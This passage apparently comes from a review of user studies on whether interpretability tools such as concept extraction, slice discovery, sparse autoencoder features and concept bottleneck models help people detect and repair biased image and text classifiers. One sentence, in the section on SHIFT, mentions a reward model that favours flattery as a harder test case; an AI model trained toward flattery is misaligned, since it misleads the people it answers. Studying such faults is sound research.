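People who ignored the explanation would be guessing and would score about 50%. Calling every attribute relevant would score 60%, and calling every one irrelevant would score 40%. A score of 32% means that the concepts led people towards wrong answers.

In the concept group, 81% called the background relevant and 68% called posture relevant, although the model relied on neither. Fewer people called the three attributes it did rely on relevant, with 46% for the legs and 32% each for colour and shape. An expert who started with the attribute most often called relevant would have investigated the background first.

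Participants' written reasons suggest that they drew sensible conclusions from a display that lacked the information they needed. A highlighted region shows where something is, but participants had to say which of its properties mattered, and colour, shape and leg position all occupy the same part of the picture. One person noted that some rows highlighted the animal and not the background, "so it could be because of color, shape or rotation".

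Many people also expected the display to highlight a relevant feature completely and consistently, and this caused problems for 38 of them. One participant reasoned that if leg position mattered, only the legs and the nearby part of the spine would be highlighted. But "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted", and the participant took this as evidence against the legs, which was worse than having no evidence because it gave them a reason for the wrong answer.

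With all three displays, some people made a different mistake. They thought that if colour mattered, every Peeky would be one colour and every Stretchy another. A bias is usually only a tendency, with exceptions, and most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. Those who thought in terms of likelihood did better.

### Whether the test was fair to extracted concepts

All the participants were lay people, including those who saw the grid and scored 81%. They all had the subject knowledge they needed, because the animals were invented and the tutorial taught everyone the same facts about them. A machine-learning expert would probably know that a highlighted region does not identify a property, but a lack of expertise can explain the gap only if concepts take more training to read than a sorted grid does. That may well be true, though the need for extra training also counts against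 a tool that is supposed to save work.

Evidence about subject experts is limited. Furby and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, ran a study with people trained in dermatology, but all of them worked with concepts they could adjust. Without a group that had no concepts, the study cannot show whether the concepts helped.

Sixt and colleagues deliberately made the attributes overlap to make the task harder, and predicted before collecting any data that concepts would therefore do worse than the grid. Snow behind a wolf is a much easier case, because a highlight on the snow can hardly mean anything else. But overlapping attributes are common outside the laboratory. Sixt and colleagues give the example of race and gender, which occupy the same parts of a photograph of a face. The bird classifier that recognised pine grosbeaks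 by the males' red plumage had a fault of this kind, since a highlight on the bird would not have shown whether its colour or its shape mattered.

A more serious objection is that the concepts were poor. The researchers extracted ten and kept the five that correlated most with the model's output, but the correlations were only 0.21 to 0.34. Squaring these shows that each concept accounted for 4% to 12% of the variation in the output. The network was also unusual in that its activations included negative numbers, so the researchers had to replace the non-negative factorisation that Zhang and colleagues had designed with an ordinary one.

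Sixt and colleagues took further measurements that may explain why the concepts were so weakly related to the output. They recorded how far the features that feed the classifier moved when one attribute changed. Changing the background moved them slightly further than changing the animal's colour did (60.3 against 53.8), but in a direction almost exactly at right angles to the one that determines the answer. Factorisation finds directions that reproduce the activations well, whether or not the classifier uses them, so it can easily produce concepts that represent something like the background. The concepts in the experiment came from an earlier layer, so this explanation is plausible but not proven.

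Factorisation can do better on more ordinary networks. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) applied non-negative factorisation to models with planted biases, including one that recognised waterbirds partly by the sea behind them. The method consistently recovered a concept dominated by the background. In tests with coloured handwritten digits, it found a colour concept in biased models and none in unbiased ones. These results show that the method can list the right concept, but no people took part, so they don't show whether a person would choose it.

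The comparison with the grid was also uneven because the grid showed the model's output for every picture, which many participants used in their reasoning. Sixt and colleagues did not sort the concept pictures by the model's output because the concepts correlated so weakly with it. An expert would normally have both concepts and outputs. The experiment therefore shows that these concepts alone were much worse than outputs alone, but it did not test what happens when people get both.

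The experiment also favored the grid in a less obvious way. The grid shows which attributes correlate with the model's answers, but not which ones cause them. Clear Peekies were mostly cubes, so cubes would have gathered on the Peeky side even if the model had ignored shape. In this experiment, the attributes that correlated with the answers were also the ones the model used, so people who confused correlation with cause still identified the right attributes. With real data, an expert who made the same mistake could easily blame an attribute the model doesn't use.

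The Peeky and Stretchy experiment cannot separate the effect of poor concepts from that of a poor display. *VisionLogic* (2025) reduces this problem in its user study by drawing the same kind of box around the regions found by ACE, CRAFT and its own method. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), a control group saw a map of the image that carried no information about the model. A similar group in the Peeky and Stretchy experiment would have shown whether highlighting misleads people even when it is unrelated to any concept.

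According to Sixt and colleagues, earlier user studies of concept extraction mostly tested whether people could match images to a concept, not whether they learned anything about the model. In one later test of CRAFT, Fel and colleagues similarly asked participants to spot the picture that did not belong with the others. People can succeed at such tasks without knowing whether the concept reflects a fault in the model.

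### Choosing the less biased of two models

A smaller study found a more favourable result for extracted concepts. *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman, 2023) examines networks that distinguish cats from dogs. The method divides each image into patches and records which patch makes each unit in a late layer respond most strongly. Units that respond to the same places across many images form a concept. To display a concept, the method switches off all units outside it, covers parts of an image one at a time, and measures how far covering each part moves the image in a ranking of its class. The parts that matter most appear brightest.

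Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues compared a network trained on about 20,000 pictures with one they trained on just 50 dark cats and 50 beige dogs, so that it would rely on coat colour. They showed 24 people eight pairs of displays, each display with a concept from one of the networks, and asked which model seemed to highlight only the parts that matter for telling cats from dogs. They did not explain bias in neural networks to the participants.

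The participants chose the less biased network in 149 of 192 answers (78%). The 11 computer experts did so in 73 of 88 answers (83%) and the 13 others in 76 of 104 (73%). All 24 people chose correctly on one pair of networks, but only 14 did on another.

This is well above chance, and the small gap between the two groups suggests that reading such displays does not take much technical knowledge. But the study had no group that worked without concepts, so the participants might have done as well by looking only at the two networks' mistakes. They could also compare the biased model with a better one, which an expert debugging a single model usually can't do.

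It is also doubtful that participants noticed the bias itself, because the planted fault concerned colour while the question was about parts of the body. A network trained on 100 pictures may highlight odd places simply because it had so little training data. People could then choose the right network without realising that the other was unsafe because it relied on dark and light fur. They would be able to pick a model this way, but they would not learn how to repair one.

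### Biases that nobody has mentioned

Participants in the Peeky and Stretchy experiment knew which five attributes to consider, but an expert with a faulty model has no such list. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used TCAV with supplied concepts to test how much this matters.

The researchers trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In each dataset, they linked one class to a planted cue, which was a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if it assigned more than 85% of images from other classes to the linked class once the cue was added, and as sound if it assigned fewer than 10%.

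The hand X-ray task was to judge the patient's stage of growth, and the ordinary concepts were six parts of the hand and wrist that a radiologist would examine. When Adebayo and colleagues also supplied the tag as a concept, TCAV revealed that the faulty model relied on it. Supplying the concept also worked for stripes, but not for blur. When they supplied only the six clinical concepts, a statistical test could not distinguish the faulty model's scores from a sound model's, so a radiologist who had never thought of the tag would have seen normal scores.

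They then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend using a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group that the model might rely on a spurious cue and told the other group nothing. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
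|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only predictions | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both TCAV and a warning tended to reject the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations is effective when the user does not already suspect the cue. Without a warning, the concept scores may still have raised some doubt, though a doubt too vague to test as a hypothesis. Unwarned people with TCAV gave the faulty model a median rating of 3, which is the middle of the scale and one point below the rating from people who saw only its predictions. They also rated it one point below the sound model, the same gap as among people who had a warning.

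Concept extraction is supposed to remove the need to suspect a cue in advance, and Adebayo and colleagues call ACE a promising answer to that problem. When they checked its first step, segmentation, the software isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the images they tried and was ineffective for stripes and blur. That might still yield enough tags to form a cluster, but a blurred background has no distinct segment for ACE to cut out. Methods that factorise whole grids of activations avoid this failure, although people would still have to recognise blur when they saw it.

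Even a perfectly extracted concept may not alert anyone to a bias. If a model relies on snow to recognise wolves, the example pictures for its "wolf" concept will all contain snow, but the viewer still has to see this repetition as a problem. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, tested whether people do. They simulated an AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger, and explained each judgement with five other pictures that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. They arranged these pictures by hand, so no concepts were supplied to or extracted from a real model, but the display resembled what many extraction tools produce.

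The person's distance from the tracks, the direction they faced and what they were doing were relevant to the danger, but the scenery behind them was not. For each feature, either all five pictures matched the one being judged or only two or three did. If all five had the same scenery, it meant the AI had included the scenery in its concept of danger. The 59 participants rated the AI's performance in 128 cases from 0 to 100.

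| Feature | All five pictures match | Only two or three match |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

People should have given lower ratings when the background stayed the same, but their ratings were almost identical and, on average, slightly higher. The two ratings differed by less than five points for 40 of the 59 participants, so the averages were not close merely because opposing preferences cancelled out. Of the other participants, 14 preferred the repeated background and five preferred a varied one.

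This result is more worrying because a video had told participants that the pictures in a concept can be too similar and that an AI with such concepts may fail in new situations. The same background across five pictures is also easy to see. A real model might rely on something subtler, such as sunny weather or a rural setting, where no scene repeats exactly.

When the distance from the tracks varied, participants preferred the background to stay the same. One would expect this combination from a model that has learned to use the scenery as a shortcut instead of the person's position. Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have wanted the AI to get at least something right. Another possibility is that participants judged whether a feature matters to danger, which is an easier question than whether the AI used it. They would then have ignored the background because it is irrelevant to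 danger, even though that irrelevance is why the AI's use of it is a fault.

The participants were novices, and nobody asked them to search for a bias. Someone debugging a model is already suspicious and would probably look harder. Still, the result and the ratings from Adebayo and colleagues together suggest that a tool should give people something specific to check, such as whether the pictures share anything that should not affect the answer.

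### When the concepts themselves are wrong

The largest of these experiments uses a concept bottleneck model, which shows its concepts as part of every decision. The model first estimates whether each concept on a fixed list is present, then calculates its answer from those estimates alone by turning a weighted sum of them into a probability. A user who thinks the model failed to detect a bird's striped chest can switch that concept on and see whether the answer changes.

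Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested concept bottleneck models with 705 people. The concepts were supplied, and limited to six per task because people find longer lists hard to handle. In the first study, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the second, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart, using visible features such as a white throat. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them.

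Participants worked alone, with the model's answer, with its answer and concepts, or with concepts they could also change. The table gives the percentage of items they judged correctly.

| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% |

People who saw either kind of concept display did better than people working alone, but not reliably better than those who saw only the model's answer. The advantage over seeing only the answer was clearer when the model was wrong about an email. In those cases, people who also saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. This suggests that concepts can counteract automation bias by giving people grounds to disagree with the model. The same comparison showed no reliable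 difference for sparrows.

About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. Excluding them raises the average for changeable concepts in the sparrow task to 86%, significantly better than the average for the answer alone. The people who remain may have been more diligent, but Bogani and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same exclusion produced no comparable improvement with the emails.

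The participants judged individual items rather than debugging a model but, as in debugging, they had to notice when the model had detected a concept wrongly. In the sparrow task, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. For emails, where it is less obvious whether a concept applies, they changed 22% and 9%. People can therefore tell right concepts from wrong ones to some extent, and do so better when the concept is something they can see, though even in the sparrow task they left two-thirds of the wrong concepts unchanged.

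Wrong concepts may also make people distrust a model that is right. Bogani and colleagues looked at this in an exploratory analysis of the sparrow task. Two of them checked by eye which concepts were present in each picture, then counted the model's errors. They left out the emails because the two checkers agreed on only 74% of those concepts, compared with 90% for the birds.

The analysis covered only cases in which the model named the right species. Among people who could not change the concepts, each wrong concept multiplied the odds of a correct answer by an estimated 0.72. At that rate, someone who would otherwise be right 90% of the time would be right about 87% of the time with one wrong concept and 82% with two. But the estimate is very uncertain. The data are compatible with multipliers from 0.32 (a large drop in the odds) to 1.59 (a moderate rise), so they do not establish that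 wrong concepts made these people less accurate.

There is somewhat better evidence that being able to change concepts makes a difference. Wrong concepts did not appear to reduce accuracy among people who could change them, and the contrast with people who could not was just statistically significant (*p* = 0.042). No picture had more than two wrong concepts, which limits what the analysis could detect. If the pattern holds, a person who can correct an error and see that the answer stays the same has less reason to reject the answer because of that error.

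## Experiments in which practitioners find and repair errors

In most of the bias experiments, people judged attributes or models that the researchers had chosen, but a practitioner has to describe a fault before anyone can test for it. Several studies have examined how well people with machine-learning training do this. Others have examined what happens to a model when people mark its unwanted concepts for removal.

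### Writing hypotheses about a model's errors

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether slice discovery, which groups similar inputs that a model gets wrong, helps people form correct hypotheses. The researchers recruited 15 computer science students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or worked in the field. The model detected objects in everyday photographs. The researchers planted no defects, because they wanted to study errors that arise naturally.

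The researchers chose five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli) and used three methods to pick groups of photographs for each. Domino groups photographs using CLIP, a separate network. PlaneSpot uses the tested model's confidence and the activations in its last hidden layer. The baseline picked photographs at random from the model's errors, as a practitioner without a tool might do. Each method produced four groups per object, for a total of 60.

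The students first saw 40 random photographs of an object, to give them a sense of the data. For each group, they saw up to 20 photographs, with a red border around those in which the model had missed the object. They described a kind of photograph on which they thought the model did badly, ticked the photographs that matched the description, and rated how hard the group was to describe. They did not know which method had produced each group. Each student worked through 12 groups in a session of 30 to 55 minutes, and three students saw each group. The study collected 180 hypotheses.

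A hypothesis counted as correct if

(accuracy on all photographs of the object) − (accuracy on those that fit the description) > 0.2.

A hypothesized fault, such as "giraffes behind fences", had to hold for such photographs in general, not just those in the group. To check this, the researchers used CLIP to search for photographs that fitted each description and confirmed up to 40 by eye. They found at least 15 matching photographs for 136 of the hypotheses and left out the other 44, some of which may have described real but rare faults.

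CLIP tends to return clear, typical pictures, which are easier for the model. The model found broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs that CLIP ranked as most typical, but in only 58% of all the broccoli photographs. Comparing a CLIP sample with the whole class would have made some correct hypotheses look wrong, so the researchers compared two CLIP samples instead.

| Source of the photographs | Correct hypotheses | Photographs fitting the description, out of 20 |
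|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only the difference in correctness between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Students found the groups from both tools easier to describe than random errors.

Given these shares, an expert would have to test about 2.9 hypotheses to find a correct one with random errors, 2.0 with PlaneSpot and 1.4 with Domino. If every hypothesis takes equally long to write and test, Domino would halve the time needed compared with random errors. This is some of the clearest evidence that an automated tool can help people with technical training find faults. Like any slice, a correct hypothesis describes where the model fails but doesn't explain why.

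PlaneSpot is closer to concept extraction than Domino because it works from the model's own activations. It did no better than Domino and possibly worse, but the tools also differ in how they cluster and rank the images, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether using activations helps.

### Why a coherent slice can mislead

Developers of slice discovery tools have often judged them by whether people can find one description that fits most of a slice. Johnson and colleagues found no significant association between how many photographs a hypothesis fitted and whether it was correct (rank correlation 0.06). Of all the hypotheses from the two tools, 61% were correct, compared with 60% of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs.

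An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a model finds the giraffe in 800 of 1,000 photographs, or 80%. The giraffe stands behind a fence in 200 of the 1,000, and the model finds it in 160 of those, also 80%. A slice discovery tool looks for similar images with many errors, so it may pick 20 of the 40 fenced giraffes that the model missed. The student sees a fence in all 20 errors and writes "giraffes behind fences". The description fits every picture the student saw, but the model is just as accurate on giraffes behind fences as on the others.

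The slice is misleading because the tool selected its photographs partly on whether the model got them wrong. Collecting more photographs of giraffes behind fences would waste effort. Johnson and colleagues note that acting on a wrong hypothesis can also make a model worse on other groups.

Several students asked to see more than the 20 photographs in the slice, and one wanted to retrieve others to check a description. Existing tools tend to retrieve the examples most similar to those that suggested the hypothesis. Johnson and colleagues propose also showing counter-evidence, such as the 160 fenced giraffes that the model found. This would make false hypotheses much easier to reject.

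The students also disagreed about what they saw. All three wrote equivalent hypotheses for only 25% of the slices from the two tools, including one slice that they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three hypotheses differed. The result of a debugging session may therefore depend on who looks at the slice. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could use this disagreement to collect several candidate explanations, although each would need a separate test.

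### Five researchers explore a news classifier

Unlike slices, which show where a model fails, sparse autoencoder (SAE) features are supposed to show what the model has learned. In September 2026, Kerrigan and colleagues published a pilot study of SAEfarer, their tool for exploring the SAE features of a news classifier. The five participants were as well prepared as almost any practitioner would be, since they were doctoral students doing research related to interpretability and all knew how SAEs work.

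Each student had a two-hour video call with the researchers. After a tutorial and a practice exercise on another model, the student spent 30 minutes exploring how the features related to the classifier's predictions and errors. The researchers suggested questions, such as which features go with mistakes, but let the students choose their own approach.

The students generally found it helpful to rank features by type of error, but it was less obvious how to rank them by overall error rate.

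The students most often lacked context. SAEfarer showed only a few words around the point where a feature was most active, and they asked to read the whole article. Some found features with high error rates whose snippets seemed to fit the model's answer just as well as the official one. Without the article, they couldn't tell whether the model was wrong or the person who labelled the article had made a mistake, and these two errors call for different repairs.

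The missing context also made it hard to test an interpretation. A student could type text into the tool to see whether it activated a feature, but a snippet copied from the examples might give a different result because the rest of the article had influenced the original activation. SAEfarer mainly presented features one at a time, but most of the students wanted to see all the features active in a given text, and some wanted to find groups of features that were active together.

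Some students doubted the features, partly because they could not interpret some of them or reproduce their behaviour. One liked the tool but said "it will be limited by the quality of the SAEs". Kerrigan and colleagues say they could try other sizes and levels of sparsity, use newer training methods, and ignore the filler tokens that pad short articles.

The students gave the tool an average of 79 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which counts as "good". But the study did not measure how well they debugged. It had no planted defect to find, no check on whether the students' conclusions were right, and no comparison group working without SAE features.

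### Letting people steer the extraction

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2021) argued in *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* for involving people in concept extraction, because image patches with similar activations may not form a concept that a person would recognise. Their system, ConceptExtract, displays patches with similar activations near each other and colours them by whether the model got them right. A user who sees a pattern among the errors picks a few patches that show it and a few that do not.

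A small network then learns to recognise the concept from the model's activations and gives every patch a score from 0 to 1. The user looks for patches with confident but wrong scores, corrects them and trains the network again. A round of training took about 50 seconds in one reported example.

Their main example is a model that marks the area of each road image occupied by lost cargo, a hazard for self-driving cars. The user notices that the model sometimes misses objects in the shadow of a tree and wonders whether this is a coincidence. After teaching the system the concept "shadow", the user finds that the model does worse on images with shadows. The researchers then added artificial shadows to the training images and trained the model further. They measured accuracy by overlap, the area shared by the prediction and the correct answer divided by the total area that either covers.

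| Model | Road, before → after | Lost cargo, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| The model under study | 75.8% → 83.6% | 50.6% → 53.1% |
| A second, stronger model | 82.8% → 82.8% | 57.4% → 58.6% |

The improvement for lost cargo is small, and the training may have helped for reasons other than the one the user suspected. The example is still a fairly complete demonstration of debugging, since it goes from an observed error to a hypothesis, a check and a repair.

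The evidence that people must steer the extraction is weaker. Zhao and colleagues showed that their small network learned concepts better when users chose and cropped the examples than when software followed the usual rule of requesting labels for the most uncertain patches. Both versions start with a concept that someone has named, and they did not compare the system with a fully automatic method such as ACE, so they did not show that steered concepts lead to more correct hypotheses. One industry computer vision expert with over 15 years of experience saw a demonstration by video call and thought the system had great potential for collecting similar difficult cases.

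Their tests also showed that human steering cannot extract a clear concept from activations that do not distinguish it. When the small network used the road model's activations, only about half of its 50 most confident examples of "dog" were correct, compared with about 90% when it used activations from a general-purpose image classifier. The road model had learned to separate cargo from road, but not to tell kinds of cargo apart.

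Language models now do much of the labelling that ConceptExtract required from its users. SemSlicer, for instance, can sort comments by any criterion that a person puts into words. Letting people pursue a pattern they notice among the errors is still useful, and Kerrigan's participants asked for something similar, a way to search for features by word.

### How removing a concept works

Once people have found an unwanted concept, the quickest repair is to stop the model from using it. This is simplest if the model's answer is a weighted sum of concept scores. With *c*ₖ for the amount of concept *k* in an input and *w*ₖ for its weight,

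score for a class = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *b*,

where *b* is a constant. Setting *w*ₖ to zero removes concept *k* from every decision. With an SAE, one instead subtracts the feature's contribution from the activation,

*a*′ = *a* − *z*ₖ*d*ₖ,

where *z*ₖ is how active the feature is and *d*ₖ is its direction, and lets the rest of the network continue from *a*′.

Neither operation needs a training run, but both can fail. Other concepts may carry the same information, so that a model without "beach" still uses "sand". The model may also have depended so heavily on the concept that little is left. Suppose a classifier calls a bird a waterbird when

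2 × (sea) + 1 × (hooked beak) − 1.5

is above zero. A gull by the sea scores 2 + 1 − 1.5 = 1.5, which is correct, and a gull in a field scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is wrong. After someone removes "sea", both gulls score −0.5. The model no longer relies on the background, but it now misclassifies every gull. Marking the right concept is therefore only part of a repair, and usually some retraining has to follow.

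### Fewer neurons to read

A person can only mark concepts if there are few enough to inspect. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, reduced the number by replacing a network's final layer. In a standard classifier for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this layer gives each category a weight for each of 2,048 neurons. Wong and colleagues fitted a new final layer that minimises

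prediction error + λ[α Σⱼ|βⱼ| + ((1 − α)/2) Σⱼβⱼ²],

where the βⱼ are the weights, and λ and α are settings. The term with absolute values pushes most weights to exactly zero. About 20 to 30 neurons per category were enough, and accuracy fell only from 74.0% to 72.2%.

The experiments used crowd workers, not practitioners. In one, workers saw pictures representing five of the neurons the model used for an unnamed category, with each neuron's weight, and predicted which of three photographs the model would match most strongly to that category. They were right 63% of the time with the new layer and 36% with the original, compared with 33% for random guessing.

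For more than 30% of the new model's errors on ImageNet, setting a single neuron to zero corrected the answer. Wong and colleagues then showed workers a misclassified photograph and a picture representing the neuron that contributed most to the wrong answer, without telling them the right or wrong category. The workers thought the neuron's pattern was present in the photograph about 70% of the time, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen neuron. This suggests that people can often see what caused the model's error. But correcting one photograph this way does not repair the model, because setting the same neuron to zero may cause errors on others.

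Wong and colleagues' most useful debugging example involves a language model that other researchers had already repaired. The original model treated mentions of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of a toxic comment. In the repaired version, Wong and colleagues found that such words made up 43% of the words associated with the neurons for non-toxic comments, so the model had apparently learned the opposite bias. When they added the word "christianity" to the end of toxic comments, the version with their simplified final layer changed its answer to non-toxic 74% of the time. The repaired model with its original final layer did so 62% of the time, so simplifying the model was not the only cause of the fault.

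In this study, the researchers formed and tested the hypothesis themselves, and they did not measure how long this took or whether other people could have done it. Much later work turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), although recent evidence for readable neurons makes the 2021 approach look more promising again.

### A person marks features for removal

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) combined human judgement with SAE features in a repair method called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They tested it on a classifier of short professional biographies that used the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could succeed by recognising either profession or gender. The test set had equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

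SHIFT begins by estimating how much each feature matters to the classifier. If *m* is the classifier's error on a biography and *z*ₖ is the activity of feature *k*, the effect of switching the feature off is roughly

−*z*ₖ × (slope of *m* with respect to *z*ₖ).

The researchers used a more accurate version of this estimate, which averages the slope at ten points between the feature's actual value and zero. This left 67 influential features. For each one, they read the texts that activated it most and looked at which words became more or less likely when they switched it off. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, such as one that promoted language associated with women, and set them to zero. The optional last step is to train the classifier a little more on the original biased data.

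| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| After removing the 55 marked features | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| After removal and further training | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| After removing 55 features chosen by software using gender labels | 88.5% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 91.9% |

The repaired classifier performed almost as well as one trained without biased data. People's choices did as well overall as the software's, and better for the worst-served group, even though only the software could use the balanced data to find the features most responsible for recognising gender. The researchers also tried the procedure with neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

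Reading 67 features at ten minutes each would take about 11 hours, which is manageable. But the researchers did the reading themselves, and they already knew about the gender bias because they had built it into the data. SHIFT is meant to work even if nobody knows the unwanted cue in advance, and this test did not show whether an expert who didn't know the cue would have marked the same features.

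*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a much easier repair: deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biased biographies and training a new classifier. This required no SAE and no reading of features. Using an early layer of the same language model, the new classifier reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% for the worst-served group. With the later layer that Marks and colleagues had used, overall accuracy was 86.5%. The post also reports that most of SHIFT's benefit came from removing just ten of the 55 features, those at the point where the model has only looked up individual words (85.6% overall and 72.3% for the worst-served group).

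The post concludes that the biographies are too simple a test for SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method. Deleting words works if someone already knows that gender is the problem and that a short list of words reveals it. Anyone reading this training data would soon have noticed that every nurse was a woman. A better test would use a bias that no word list can capture. The post's examples include improving a detector of deception and stopping a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training, from favouring flattery.

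### How the human dropped out of the test

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) turned SHIFT into an automatic measure of SAE quality. They applied it to product reviews as well as biographies, and replaced the human judge with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave the model five passages that activated a feature and the five words the feature promoted most, and had it rate from 0 to 4 how related the feature was to each concept.

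The researchers labelled 60 examples by hand and adjusted their instructions to the language model where its ratings differed from theirs. They measured the remaining agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance).

Agreement was moderate after tuning on the same kind of judgement, with a kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. For example, two judges have a kappa of 0.44 if they agree on 80% of cases when chance alone would produce 64% agreement. The language model tended to miss features that were related to a concept.

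Their score for a repair is the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

score = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before)/(accuracy with unbiased training − accuracy before).

For the original SHIFT experiment, this gives (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) ≈ 0.86 before the further training. Karvonen and colleagues scored many SAEs with and without the language model's judgement, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.81, so leaving the judge out changed the ranking of SAEs only modestly. It also made the test much faster.

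*SAEBench* dropped the judge altogether to avoid its cost and possible biases. Its test for removing spurious correlations instead selects the features that contribute most to a classifier trained to recognise the unwanted cue. People and a language model checked these features and found that they generally matched the intended concept. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) still uses this version to evaluate SAEs.

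Automating SHIFT made it practical to compare many SAEs, but someone has to name the unwanted cue in advance, so the automated version leaves out the part of SHIFT that resembles debugging.

### Six students remove concepts from image classifiers

In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025), six computer science graduate students did the marking instead of the researchers. Each student worked on two kinds of concept bottleneck model, which base their answers only on concept scores. PIP-Net extracts its concepts from the training images and shows each as a set of image patches. The post-hoc concept bottleneck model uses concepts that people supplied as words, such as "beach" or "hooked seabird beak".

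Both the PIP-Net and the word-based models had learned to use backgrounds. The models that told waterbirds from landbirds relied on whether water or land was behind the bird, and those that told cats from dogs relied on whether the scene was indoors or outdoors. The students read a short explanation of shortcuts, with wolves and snow as the example, and marked the concepts that seemed irrelevant to the task. A PIP-Net model has roughly 100 to 200 concepts and a word-based model 10 to 30, so a student who worked through all four models had to consider several hundred concepts.

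After removing the marked concepts, Enouen and Galhotra compared ordinary retraining with a method of their own, CBDebug. It uses the model's scores for the unwanted concepts to find training images that go against the bias, and gives them more weight. To do this, it makes a second copy of the data in which the class labels are shuffled, so that they no longer have any connection to the background. A small classifier estimates the probability η that an image's combination of concept scores and label comes from the shuffled copy, and the image's weight is

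*u* = η/(1 − η).

A waterbird by the sea is typical of the real data and might have η = 0.3, which gives a weight of about 0.43. A waterbird in a forest is more typical of the shuffled data and might have η = 0.8, which gives a weight of 4. CBDebug also adds pieces of the unwanted concept, such as bamboo, to some low-weight images to weaken the link further. The table shows accuracy on the group the model classifies least accurately, such as waterbirds on land.

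| Model and task | Original | Concepts removed | Removed, then ordinary retraining | Removed, then CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, birds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, cats and dogs | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Word concepts, birds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Word concepts, cats and dogs | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

Removing the concepts improved PIP-Net slightly but made the word-based models considerably worse. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that these models, which had so few concepts, had relied on the background instead of useful concepts, so the removal left them with little to use. After ordinary retraining, models often relied on other background concepts. In one bird model, "water" and "bamboo" replaced "beach" and "forest" among the most important concepts. CBDebug's model relied more on features such as a duck-like body.

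The same human effort can therefore help or harm a model, depending on how the model is changed afterwards. An expert who correctly marked "beach", removed it and saw the accuracy fall might wrongly conclude that the hypothesis was mistaken. The gains from CBDebug were also uneven. For the word-based bird model, the standard deviation across the six sessions was 16 percentage points.

Students who marked the same PIP-Net model agreed on 98% of the bird concepts and 82% of the cat and dog concepts. Agreement on the word concepts was only 51% and 45%. Patches that show sand instead of a bird are easy to reject, but it may be harder to judge a concept's relevance from a word alone. The students were told that the models contained shortcuts and, for PIP-Net, to mark concepts that did not focus on the right object. This is easier than finding an unknown fault. In addition, no group tried to repair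 the models without seeing concepts.

Enouen and Galhotra also gave the word concepts to GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model already old at the time, and asked it to mark the spurious ones. On average, it marked more concepts than the students did.

| Worst-group accuracy | Birds | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Removal only, students' marks | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removal only, GPT-3.5's marks | 2.5% | 79.6% |
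| CBDebug, students' marks | 51.9% | 89.3% |
| CBDebug, GPT-3.5's marks | 58.3% | 87.5% |

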